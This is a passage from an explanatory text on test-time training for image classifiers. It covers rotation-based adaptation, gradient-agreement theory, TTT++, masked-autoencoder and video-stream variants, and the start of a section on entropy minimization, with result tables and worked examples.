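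Test-time training updates the classifier before it predicts, whereas in dynamic evaluation the model has to predict before it updates. The score is still fair because the rotation update does not use the photograph's class.

### One trunk, two branches

The network is Y-shaped. Its lower layers, the trunk, turn pixels into features. A main branch uses those features to predict the class, and an auxiliary branch uses them to predict the rotation. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used a 26-layer network with three groups of layers. The first two groups form the trunk, and each branch has its own version of the third. For ImageNet, they used an 18-layer network with four groups and split it after the third.

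Before the network goes into use, it trains on ordinary labelled photographs to reduce the sum of two losses:

total loss = classification loss + rotation loss

Each loss changes its own branch, and both change the trunk, which therefore has to develop features that serve both tasks. This stage is called joint training. At test time only the rotation loss remains, and the procedure for a new image is:

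1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, rotate them, and compute the rotation loss.
2. Take a gradient step on the trunk's weights, leaving the main branch alone.
3. After the last step, classify the image with the new trunk and the old main branch.

Also updating the auxiliary branch made a negligible difference. The learning rate was 0.001, the same as at the end of ordinary training, so it did not need tuning on corrupted images.

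Batch normalization works poorly with this procedure because a batch of copies of one image gives unreliable estimates of the usual mean and variance. Sun and colleagues replaced it with group normalization, which computes these statistics within each image.

### Ten steps and a reset, or one step kept

Sun and colleagues tested an episodic version and an online version. The episodic version takes ten gradient steps on an image, classifies it, and restores the trained weights before the next image. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated weights, so its trunk has accumulated 10,000 updates after 10,000 images.

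By the paper's formula, a prediction with adaptation takes 2 × the batch size × the number of steps times as long as ordinary classification. With 32 copies in a batch and ten steps, for example, the episodic version would take 640 times as long. In preliminary trials, a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 worked almost as well as ten steps at 0.001. Another shortcut was to skip images whose rotation loss was already low. This left only about 20% of the images to adapt on, including most of the ones the classifier got wrong.

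### Errors on corrupted images

The main experiment used CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The figures are the percentages of images misclassified. The plain network was trained only on classification, and the jointly trained network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

| Corruption | Plain | Joint training | Episodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
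| Shot noise | 47.2 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 22.6 |
| Impulse noise | 56.1 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 30.6 |
| Defocus blur | 23.7 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Glass blur | 51.7 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 34.4 |
| Motion blur | 24.3 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 18.3 |
| Zoom blur | 26.3 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.1 |
| Snow | 25.6 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Frost | 34.4 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| Fog | 28.1 | 27.5 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
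| Contrast | 25.0 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 15.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 27.4 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 18.1 |
| JPEG compression | 29.8 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Average of the 15 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 20.4 |

Episodic adaptation lowered the error on every corruption compared with joint training, but by at most 4.4 points. The online version lowered it much more, cutting the error on pixelated images by almost two thirds and roughly halving it on Gaussian and shot noise.

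On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the plain network classified 13.4% of images correctly on average. Episodic adaptation raised this to 16.4% and online adaptation to 33.7%. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 3.1% with episodic adaptation and to 26.3% with online adaptation. Online adaptation did not help under glass blur, where accuracy stayed at 6.6%. In the ImageNet-C streams that Sun and colleagues plotted, accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000-image stream.

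Noisy gradients from single images would explain the gap between the two versions. All the images in a stream share one corruption, so over thousands of steps the noise from individual images tends to cancel out, while the effect of the corruption remains. In the doctoral thesis *Test-Time Training*, Sun (2023) also gives another explanation, which would favour the episodic version, that a separate model for each image need not use capacity on all the others. Sun grants that most of the results support the first explanation but says the second is the one to believe, and describes the understanding of even the basic algorithm as "only intuitive at best".

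### How much of the gain comes from adaptation

The jointly trained network is the source model here, because it is what the user would have without adaptation. The paper measures some gains against the plain network, which was trained differently, so those gains include the benefit of joint training. For example, the reported 38-point improvement on pixelation is 33.5 points when measured from the source model.

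Hendrycks and others had already found that jointly training a classifier to predict rotations makes it more robust, even if its weights never change afterwards. Sun and colleagues improved on that version of joint training, so they compared their adapted networks with a strong baseline. The next table breaks down the gains in percentage points. The last two columns both start from the jointly trained network.

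| Test images | Gain from joint training | Further gain, episodic | Further gain, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | not reported |
| Video frames, 30 classes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Video frames, 7 classes | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

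Joint training improved results by about a point in every condition. The gain from adaptation depended on how much the images differed from the training data. On clean or mildly corrupted images, episodic adaptation added less than joint training had. On heavily corrupted images, it added about twice as much as joint training, and online adaptation added at least ten times as much.

CIFAR-10.1 and the video frames test the method on natural images without artificial corruption. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs, and its makers followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. People find the two sets equally easy, but the plain network's error rose from 8.9% on the old test images to 17.4% on the new ones. Joint training reduced this to 16.7%, and episodic adaptation reduced it to 15.9%, which is 16 fewer misclassified photographs than with joint training. Sun and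 colleagues write that no earlier method had improved an existing model on this set, and they acknowledge that the gain is small relative to the drop in accuracy.

In the video test, a network trained on still photographs had to sort one frame from each of 1,109 short clips into 30 classes. The plain network got 62.7% right, joint training 63.5%, episodic adaptation 63.8% and the online version 64.3%. The difference between joint training and episodic adaptation is about three frames. The gains are in the same direction as those on corrupted images, but they are too small to establish much about natural distribution shifts.

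The choice of normalization mattered more than either joint training or episodic adaptation. When Sun and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10-C experiment with batch normalization, the plain network's average error was 46.5%, about 12 points higher than with group normalization. Joint training left this average almost unchanged, at 46.6%. Episodic adaptation cut it to 35.9%, which is still slightly worse than the plain network with group normalization and no adaptation. The online version did not work with batch normalization, because errors in the batch statistics built up over thousands of steps. The paper also does not compare against re-estimated batch statistics, which would have been a natural baseline for the online version.

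Joint training does not ensure that later steps on the auxiliary task will help. *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) used a similar network but replaced rotation with the task of giving similar features to two altered copies of an image. Joint training, together with stronger data augmentation, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 64.3% to 74.0%. Adapting the network on each test image then lowered the average to 73.5%, and accuracy fell on nine of the 15 corruptions.

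### A worked example with two features

Whether a step on the auxiliary task helps the main task depends on how the two gradients relate. Sun and colleagues explain this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The trunk multiplies the input x by a set of weights A to get a few features. The main branch is a list of weights v, and its prediction is the sum of the features weighted by v, written v·Ax. The auxiliary branch does the same with its own weights w. Both losses are half the squared error:

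main loss = ½ (y₁ − v·Ax)²

auxiliary loss = ½ (y₂ − w·Ax)²

The auxiliary target y₂ is known, and the main target y₁ is not. A gradient step of size η on the auxiliary loss changes the trunk to

new A = A + η × (y₂ − w·Ax) × w x

Putting the new trunk into the main branch gives the main error after the step:

new main error = old main error − η × auxiliary error × (v·w) × x²

Here "error" means the target minus the prediction, and v·w measures how much the two branches rely on the same features in the same way. A small step shrinks the main error if both errors have the same sign and v·w is positive, or if they have opposite signs and v·w is negative. Otherwise it makes the main error larger.

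Suppose the input is 1, the trunk is (0.5, 0.2), the main branch is (1, 0), and the main target is 1. The main prediction is 0.5, so the main loss is 0.125. Now take a step of size 0.5 on each of two possible auxiliary tasks:

| | Branch (1, 1), target 1 | Branch (−1, 1), target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary prediction before the step | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Auxiliary error before the step | 0.3 | 0.3 |
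| Trunk after the step | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.045 → 0 | 0.045 → 0 |
| Main prediction | 0.5 → 0.65 | 0.5 → 0.35 |
| Main loss | 0.125 → 0.061 | 0.125 → 0.211 |

With the auxiliary branch (1, 1), the step raises both features. The main branch uses the first feature, which was too low, so the main loss falls by half. With the auxiliary branch (−1, 1), the step lowers the first feature, and the main loss rises by more than two thirds. The auxiliary loss falls from 0.045 to zero in both cases, so it does not show which update helped the main task.

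The step size also matters. With the branch (1, 1), a step of about 1.67 would bring the main prediction exactly to 1, and any step larger than 3.33 would overshoot so far that the main loss increased. Finding the best step requires the main target, which is what the network is trying to predict.

### The gradient-agreement theorem

Sun and colleagues extend the example to other models using the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive when a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. In the worked example, it is +0.15 for the branch (1, 1) and −0.15 for the branch (−1, 1).

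Their Theorem 1 assumes that the main loss is convex in the weights (its graph is bowl-shaped) and β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the weights move). It also assumes that neither loss's gradient is ever longer than some number G. If the inner product of the two gradients on a given image is greater than a positive number ε, then one step on the auxiliary loss with learning rate ε / (βG²) always lowers the main loss on that image.

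The reason is short. For any β-smooth loss,

new main loss ≤ old main loss − η × inner product + ½ β η² × (length of auxiliary gradient)²

The middle term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the last term is an upper bound on the damage from going too far. With the theorem's learning rate, the benefit is more than ε² / (βG²) and the damage is at most ε² / (2βG²), so the main loss falls by more than ε² / (2βG²).

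The paper's proof also uses convexity, but this inequality does not need it, which helps because the loss of a deep network is not convex. The other conditions are harder to meet in practice. Nobody knows β or G for a real classifier, and the theorem covers only one step, while the episodic version takes ten.

Sun and colleagues therefore measured how gradient agreement relates to improvement in their actual network. For each of the 75 CIFAR-10-C test sets (15 corruptions at five severities), they compared the average inner product of the two gradients on the trunk with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the online version.

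These correlations are high, but they are between averages over whole test sets, while the theorem is about single images. Corruption severity may also explain part of them. A heavily corrupted image tends to produce large losses and therefore large gradients, which increase the inner product even if the angle between the gradients stays the same. Heavy corruption also leaves more errors to correct. Since episodic adaptation hardly hurt on any of the 75 sets, the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when the inner product is negative.

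### Why nobody can check agreement in use

Computing the inner product requires a label for the main task. Sun and colleagues had labels from their benchmark, but images from a street camera don't come with labels.

Even the sign depends on the label, so it can't be worked out from the image, the network and the auxiliary task alone. In the example with the branch (1, 1), the step moves the main prediction from 0.5 to 0.65, which lowers the loss to 0.061 if the main target is 1 but raises it to 0.211 if the target is 0. The network's own prediction could stand in for the label, but the check would then be least reliable on the images that the network gets wrong.

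Engineers can use labelled data to measure beforehand how well the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses agree. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, used the angle between these gradients during training, where labels exist, to detect when an auxiliary loss was helping the main task and when it began to hurt. For test-time training, the question is whether agreement on the training data predicts a gain on data from a different source.

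Truong, Lazovik and Degeler (2026) give some evidence on this in *T3R*, using models that predict the next state of a water supply network. They compared 12 auxiliary tasks, measuring gradient agreement on training data from one water network and the effect of a single adaptation step on another. Agreement is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so their length does not affect it. The task with by far the highest agreement, 0.12, was filling in hidden measurements, and it reduced the prediction error by 31%. Two tasks with agreement just above 0.01 reduced it by 4% to 6%. Below that, the pattern did not hold. A task with agreement of 0.008 raised the error by almost 5%, and one with agreement very slightly below zero reduced it by about as much.

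Truong and colleagues then used the winning task on nine other water datasets. The average error was 0.364 with ordinary test-time training and 0.362 for the jointly trained model without adaptation. The task, which they had chosen using a measurement on training data, had worked very well on one new network but did not reduce the average error on these nine.

*ForkMerge* (2023) reports an even weaker link in ordinary training on several tasks at once. Conflicting gradients did not correlate strongly with harm to the main task, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the loss on the same image immediately after one step. The goal of training is accuracy on new examples, which a conflicting task can improve by limiting overfitting.

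### The airplanes

Rotation prediction failed in an instructive way on one class of video frames. Sun and colleagues took the seven classes that the video collection shares with CIFAR-10, shrank the frames to CIFAR-10's size, and ran the CIFAR-10 network on them. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Class | Plain | Joint training | Episodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 67.9 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
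| Bird | 35.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Car | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Dog | 14.7 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Cat | 52.0 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Horse | 42.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Ship | 66.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Average | 41.4 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

Adaptation helped with dogs and ships but made no difference for airplanes. The ship figures are consistent with a class of only nine images, in which case the 11-point gain comes from a single image. Sun and colleagues found black margins on two sides of most airplane frames. If the margins are on the left and right, a quarter turn moves them to the top and bottom, so the network can detect the turn without using anything about the airplane.

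The margins do not show whether a frame is upright or upside down, and Sun and colleagues note that even people often cannot tell when the frame shows an airplane against the sky. The rotation task on these frames was therefore partly trivial and partly impossible, and neither part is useful for training. When the network already gives the correct rotation a probability of 99%, the gradient is close to zero and the trunk's weights hardly change. When the rotation is impossible to judge, the gradient can be large, but following it only makes the network memorize the orientation of that one frame. Sun and colleagues concluded that the auxiliary task has to be both well defined and non-trivial.

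For the airplanes this only added computing time, since accuracy stayed at 70.2%. But Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, found that rotation reduced accuracy on several kinds of object that look much the same from every angle, such as jellyfish. They replaced the rotation task with filling in hidden parts of the image. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes a network that judged an upright cat to be rotated by 270 degrees, even as it grew more confident that the image showed a cat. A network can evidently be right about the class and wrong about the rotation, in which case the rotation loss is a poor guide to how well it is classifying.

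Rotation is still used, and *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) applies it at test time to language models that also take images. Test-time training also still depends on a well-matched task, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends the method where engineers can change the original training to include such a task.

### Is forgetting harmless?

The online version keeps every change, so a trunk that adapts to fog may get worse on clear-weather images. Sun and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the network has already classified the earlier test images and would adapt again if one of them came back. They also expect little harm from forgetting the training set, because the network has already learned both tasks together.

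Sun and colleagues go further and suggest that forgetting can be an advantage. They compared the online version with a domain adaptation method that also uses rotation prediction. That method trained on the labelled training images and the entire unlabelled corrupted test set before classifying anything, while the online version had to classify each test image having seen only that one and the ones before it. The online version still had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, losing only on impulse noise and contrast. Their explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that work on both clean and corrupted images, while the online version can give up features that are useful only for clean images.

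This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate forgetting, because the two methods also differ in how they train. The paper does not report how well a network still classified clean images after adapting to a corruption, which would have measured forgetting directly.

The argument also assumes that the distribution shift in the stream stays the same or changes smoothly, and Sun and colleagues state that the online version is meant for such streams. In the main experiments the shift stayed the same, because each stream contained one corruption at one severity. The researchers also shuffled the images first, so the classes were well mixed.

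A further experiment on CIFAR-10-C tested smooth change by steadily increasing Gaussian, shot or impulse noise from severity 1 to severity 5 over the stream. Every method made more errors as the noise increased, but the online version's error rose more slowly than that of the jointly trained network or the episodic version. On Gaussian and shot noise, it again beat the domain adaptation method. The changes it had kept from earlier images were useful because adapting to slightly weaker noise prepared it for the noise that came next.

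A street camera will not always get such a stream. If the fog lifts within a minute, the first clear image reaches a trunk that has been trained for thousands of steps on foggy ones. The network does adapt to that image before classifying it, but only with a single step from the fog-adapted weights, at a learning rate of 0.001. The episodic version would start from the original weights, so it would have no adaptation to fog to undo.

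## Later auxiliary tasks for images and video

Rotation prediction is too easy or too hard for many photographs, as the airplane frames showed. In three papers released between 2021 and 2023, researchers looked for more reliable methods, first by limiting how the trunk changes during adaptation and then by changing the auxiliary task.

### How practice on the auxiliary task can do harm

In *TTT++* (2021), Liu, Kothari and colleagues built a small problem in which test-time training fails. The data are points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents. The main task is to tell which crescent a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to tell which side of a straight line between the crescents it is on. The two labels agree for most points. A small network with a shared trunk learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. Liu and colleagues then moved and rotated all the points together,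 in 150 setups, and trained the network on the auxiliary task at the new positions.

This helped a great deal with the main task after mild shifts, but the benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one severe case, accuracy on the main task did not improve, and the network's boundary between the crescents moved further from the correct position.

This is probably because a large shift moves the features into a region where neither branch was trained. Many changes to the trunk would then lower the auxiliary loss, but only some would also move the features back to the correct side of the main branch's boundary, and the auxiliary loss does not distinguish these from the rest.

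Liu and colleagues' remedy is to keep a record of the training features. After training, they compute the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features (how far the two rise and fall together), and store these numbers with the model. At test time the loss becomes

test loss = auxiliary loss + λ × (squared distance between the means + squared distance between the covariances)

where λ sets how strongly the test features have to match the stored record. They add a similar term for the output of the auxiliary branch. In the severe case, this version raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

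A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at this point, so a small batch gives a poor estimate of their covariances. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a queue of features from recent batches. On foggy CIFAR-100 images (100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten), feature matching with batches of 64 gave an error of 40.3%. A queue of 16 such batches reduced it to 36.0%.

The matching makes sense only if the classes appear in the test data in roughly their usual proportions, which their theory also assumes. After a label shift, such as the street camera's move to a motorway, the average features should change, but this loss would pull them back.

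### Telling images apart

Liu and colleagues also replaced rotation with a contrastive task. Their method makes two altered copies of every image in a batch and trains the network to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. A batch of 256 images produces 512 copies, so each copy has one correct partner among 511 candidates. The loss is the cross-entropy of picking that partner.

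They chose this task after working out how closely an auxiliary task must relate to the main one. Suppose adaptation goes so far that the features keep nothing about an image except its auxiliary label. If the features still match those from training in other respects, the main branch's accuracy is

sum over auxiliary labels of P(auxiliary label) × sum over classes of P(class | auxiliary label)²

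With two classes and an auxiliary label that matches the class 90% of the time, this gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A 70% match gives 58%, and a 50% match gives 50%, the same as guessing.

Under this formula, rotation should be useless. The program picks the angle at random, so the angle is unrelated to the class, and the predicted accuracy with ten equally common classes is 10%. Rotation works better than that, presumably because the formula describes the extreme case where the features lose everything except the angle, and adaptation stops long before then. Liu and colleagues accept that there may be a considerable gap between their theory and their experiments.

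The experiments used ResNet-50 and batches of 256 images. VisDA-C is a 12-class benchmark with synthetic training images and real test images. The figures are error rates in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 | 58.7 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 15.7 | 43.3 | 14.1 | 48.1 |
| Rotation | 14.3 | 40.4 | 11.0 | not reported |
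| Feature matching alone | 11.9 | 35.8 | 12.1 | 39.6 |
| Contrastive task alone | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| Contrastive task and matching | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 |

The second row gives a comparison missing from the 2020 rotation paper. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the batch statistics gives about nine tenths of the improvement that rotation gives, without any gradient steps. On the natural photographs of CIFAR-10.1, re-estimation lowers performance, while the contrastive task improves it. Some of that improvement may come from joint training, since the table does not include a jointly trained network with its weights frozen.

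Some classes also gained little or nothing, which the averages don't show. On VisDA-C the full method still misclassified 83% of knives, and its error on cars was 31.7%, compared with 30.6% for the frozen network.

Bartler and colleagues had used a similar task and seen accuracy fall slightly when they adapted to single images. Liu and colleagues adapted on large batches of images that shared the same shift, and their task also used the other images in the batch. Either difference might explain the result, but neither group tested which one does.

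### Filling in hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues returned to the harder setting of adapting to one image at a time. They cut each image into 196 patches, hid 147 at random, and had the network reconstruct the hidden ones from the other 49. The loss was the average squared error of the pixels. Nearby parts of almost any natural image are related, so the task rarely becomes trivial or impossible the way rotation prediction does.

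Gandelsman and colleagues used a large vision Transformer as the trunk. It processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words, and it had already been trained to reconstruct ImageNet images. They froze the trunk and trained only the main branch, a smaller Transformer with 86 million weights, to classify images from the trunk's features.

Fine-tuning the trunk and the main branch together, as is usual, gave a more accurate classifier before any test-time updates, averaging 34.4% on ImageNet-C at severity 5, against 32.1% for a main branch trained on a frozen trunk. But the fine-tuned model adapted poorly, because fine-tuning creates features that serve only classification, and reconstruction steps at test time erase them. A main branch trained on a frozen trunk relies on features that reconstruction already needs.

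At test time, each step uses 128 copies of the image with different patches hidden. After 20 steps the network classifies the complete image, and its original trained weights are restored before the next image. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also mattered. Accuracy fell after too many steps with AdamW, which was used in the original training, and without labels there was no way to know when to stop. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, accuracy was still rising after 20 steps.

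The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5 for six of the 15 corruptions. The averages cover all 15.

| Corruption | Frozen | 10 steps, 75% hidden | 10 steps, 90% hidden | 20 steps, 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.3 | 67.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| Contrast | 6.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 31.6 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 38.6 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.4 | 25.1 | 21.4 | 30.5 |
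| Snow | 35.9 | 37.9 | 27.2 | 42.8 |
| Average of the 15 | 32.1 | 39.6 | 34.8 | 43.3 |

With 20 steps, accuracy improved on every corruption and rose by 11 points on average. Episodic adaptation with rotation had added about 2 points on the same benchmark, though to a much weaker network. The 20-step result is about 9 points above that of the fine-tuned classifier, which an engineer would otherwise use.

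The harm appears under milder corruptions and different settings. After ten steps, accuracy fell slightly under changed brightness at severities 4 and 5. It also fell from 51.0% to 49.7% under elastic distortion at severity 2, although at severity 5 it improved more under elastic distortion than under any other corruption. Hiding 90% of the patches instead of 75% lowered accuracy on snow by almost 9 points compared with the frozen network. So a task that works well at one level of difficulty can reduce accuracy at another, which Gandelsman and colleagues could detect because they had labels.

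The method also helped on other ImageNet variants. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models get wrong, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and origami. The gain was small on a century of American yearbook portraits, where the task was to classify gender. When the model was trained on the oldest quarter of the photographs and tested on the newest, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.4%, or about 15 more correct classifications out of 5,062 portraits.

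### Why one image can be enough

Gandelsman and colleagues were dissatisfied with the gradient-agreement explanation because it leaves open which tasks have gradients that agree. They offered an explanation based on bias and variance instead. A frozen model is biased toward the conditions it was trained in. A model fitted only to the test image has no such bias, but depends heavily on the peculiarities of that image. A model between these two should do better than the frozen one.

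They proved this for a simple linear model. The model summarizes each input by its position along one direction, the one in which the training data vary most, and predicts from that position. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training data and x the test input, written as a column of numbers. Adaptation replaces Σ with

(1 − α) × Σ + α × x xᵀ

and uses the direction of greatest variation in this mixture. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 the model forgets the training data.

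Suppose the data have two dimensions, with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the trained direction is horizontal. A corruption then rotates every point by 30 degrees. The point (2, 0) moves to (1.73, 1), and adapting to it with α = 0.5 turns the mixture's main direction by 17 degrees, more than halfway to the correct direction. But the point (1, −1) moves to (1.37, −0.37), and adapting to it turns the main direction 6 degrees the wrong way.

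The theorem shows that some α above zero gives a smaller average error on test inputs than α = 0. It assumes that the corruption is a rotation of this kind (in any number of dimensions), that the old and new directions still overlap, and that the training data vary equally in all directions except the main one. It does not give the right α, and in a real network the number of steps and the learning rate take the place of α.

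### Adapting to a video as it plays

A single image gives a noisy signal, but a video supplies many similar images. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the reconstruction task to video. (The lead author, Renhao Wang, is not the Wang of the Tent paper.) The results here are from the 2025 journal version.

The main task is segmentation, which means labelling the parts of an image. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, instance segmentation outlines each separate object, and panoptic segmentation does both. The network first trains on segmentation and reconstruction together, using still images. Then, for each new video frame, it takes one training step on reconstruction with a batch drawn from the latest 16 frames, segments the current frame, and keeps the updated weights for the next frame. At ten frames a second, those 16 frames cover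 1.6 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested this on KITTI-STEP, a set of driving videos lasting up to 106 seconds, and on COCO Videos, three recordings of about five minutes each that they made while walking indoors and outdoors.

| Method | COCO Videos, instance | COCO Videos, panoptic | KITTI-STEP, validation | KITTI-STEP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, after joint training | 16.5 | 13.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
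| Each frame alone, then reset | 35.4 | 20.1 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Whole video at once | 33.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| Window, weights reset | 35.7 | 20.2 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Weights kept, no window | 36.1 | 20.7 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Weights kept and window | 37.6 | 21.7 | 55.4 | 54.3 |

On COCO Videos, adapting to each frame alone gave about nine tenths of the gain in instance segmentation, but on the driving videos it gave none. All of the improvement there came from memory, mostly from keeping the weights from one frame to the next. Averaging the frozen network's predictions over neighbouring frames added only 0.4 points on KITTI-STEP, so smoother output does not explain the result. Adaptation took 4.1 seconds per frame, compared with 1.8 for the frozen network.

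### When forgetting old frames helps

In the row for the whole video, the network trained on every frame, including future ones, before segmenting any. Wang and colleagues chose the number of training steps that gave each video its best test score. Surprisingly, the network still did worse than the version that had only the latest frames, and on KITTI-STEP it did worse than the frozen network.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that old frames stop being relevant. If someone has just walked into a lecture hall, training on frames from the street outside adapts the network to the wrong scene. The window experiment supports this more directly, because it held computation fixed and changed only how far back the frames came from. As the window grew, scores first rose and then fell. The best window was longer on COCO Videos than on KITTI-STEP, but they kept the 16-frame window they had chosen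 on KITTI-STEP.

"Forgetting" here means leaving old frames out of new training batches. The weights still carry traces of everything since the start of the video.

The benefit depends on neighbouring frames being alike. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of the KITTI-STEP validation videos, the adapting network performed worse than the frozen one. In the earlier tests with synthetic corruptions, all images in a stream had the same corruption, so old images were as useful as new ones and there was no reason to drop them.

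They also derive a bound on the extra error from a window of k frames. Up to a constant, it is

k² × β² × η² + σ² / k

where η is the most that one frame can differ from the next, β is how strongly such differences affect the main loss's gradient, and σ² is the variance of the difference between the main and auxiliary gradients. A longer window averages out noise, which shrinks the second term, but it brings in older scenes, which increases the first. The best k is proportional to the cube root of σ² / (β²η²), so if frames change eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long. The proof assumes that the gradients differ only by noise that averages to zero. That assumption leaves out a task that consistently pulls the wrong way.

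*Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (Modi, Noel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and tests it on videos of city walks up to three hours long. The 16-frame method got worse after about 50 minutes. The paper's own network takes a step to undo its adaptation to each frame that leaves the window, and its performance stayed stable. Extending its memory of past frames helped up to 50 frames and then hurt. The network also skips frames that add little new information and predicts the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one, so forgetting explains only part of its better scores.

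Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, made forgetting reversible. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of several places, using labelled video. During use, the reconstruction loss adjusts only how much each adapter contributes. On a walk across a campus, this scored 0.458, against 0.475 for always using the correct adapter and 0.450 for a single model trained on all the places. The difference from the single model is about as large as the variation between training runs. Specializing and forgetting did not always help. On an action-recognition dataset, the model trained on everything was clearly better, at 74.7% against 69.9%.

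### Choosing the task in advance

Reconstruction suits more images than rotation does, but Gandelsman and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to produce useful features for every main task and every distribution shift. For example, reconstructing single frames did not improve results on the driving videos. Engineers can rule out a plainly unsuitable task by looking at the images, but so far they have needed labelled test data to find out whether a reasonable task will help, and at what difficulty and for how many steps.

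Another approach is to make the two tasks compatible before the model is deployed. In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) first measured the conflict in an ordinary Y-shaped network with Liu and colleagues' contrastive task. After 20 rounds of adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, the average distance between the trunk's features and those the classifier had learned to use grew from 83 to 108. They then trained two separate networks, one for each task, and taught the contrastive one to produce features that match the classifier's. When this network adapted, the distance hardly changed, from 192 to 190. The two networks' distances are on different scales, so only the changes are comparable.

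The aligned network reached 87.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 81.5% for TTT++ and 66.0% for an ordinary frozen ResNet-50. It beat the frozen network on all 15 corruptions, while TTT++ did worse than the frozen network on four, including defocus blur, where TTT++ scored 86.0% and the frozen network 90.9%. The size of the lead over TTT++ is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues had reported 90.2% for TTT++ on the same benchmark. Part of the aligned network's advantage existed before adaptation, since it scored 71.7% with its weights frozen.

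*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists this among several recent methods that address the mismatch directly, and notes that these methods need extra design during the original training or prior knowledge of how the tasks relate. Barbeau and colleagues' version can start from an existing classifier but still needs the training images for the alignment.

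## Tent and entropy minimization

An auxiliary task has to suit both the images and the main task, and engineers usually have to build it into the original training. Entropy minimization avoids both requirements because its training signal comes from the model's own predictions on the main task. Researchers first used it as an aid to ordinary training, where correct labels could constrain it.

### Learning from unlabelled examples

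Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), considered a classifier with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trained it on a sum of two terms:

total loss = cross-entropy on the labelled examples + λ × entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled examples

where λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. They point out that an unlabelled example carries no information about the classes unless one assumes something about how inputs and classes are related. Their assumption was that the classes are well separated, so that few examples lie near the boundary between them. Predictions are least certain near the boundary, so lowering their entropy tends to move the boundary into a gap between clusters of examples.

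On artificial two-class data, the average error across 75 combinations of sample size and class overlap was 14.9% without the unlabelled examples and 14.1% with them. With correct labels for every example it was 10.4%, so the entropy term gave less than a fifth of the improvement that the missing labels would have given. Unlabelled examples helped most when the classes overlapped least. On photographs of seven facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty.

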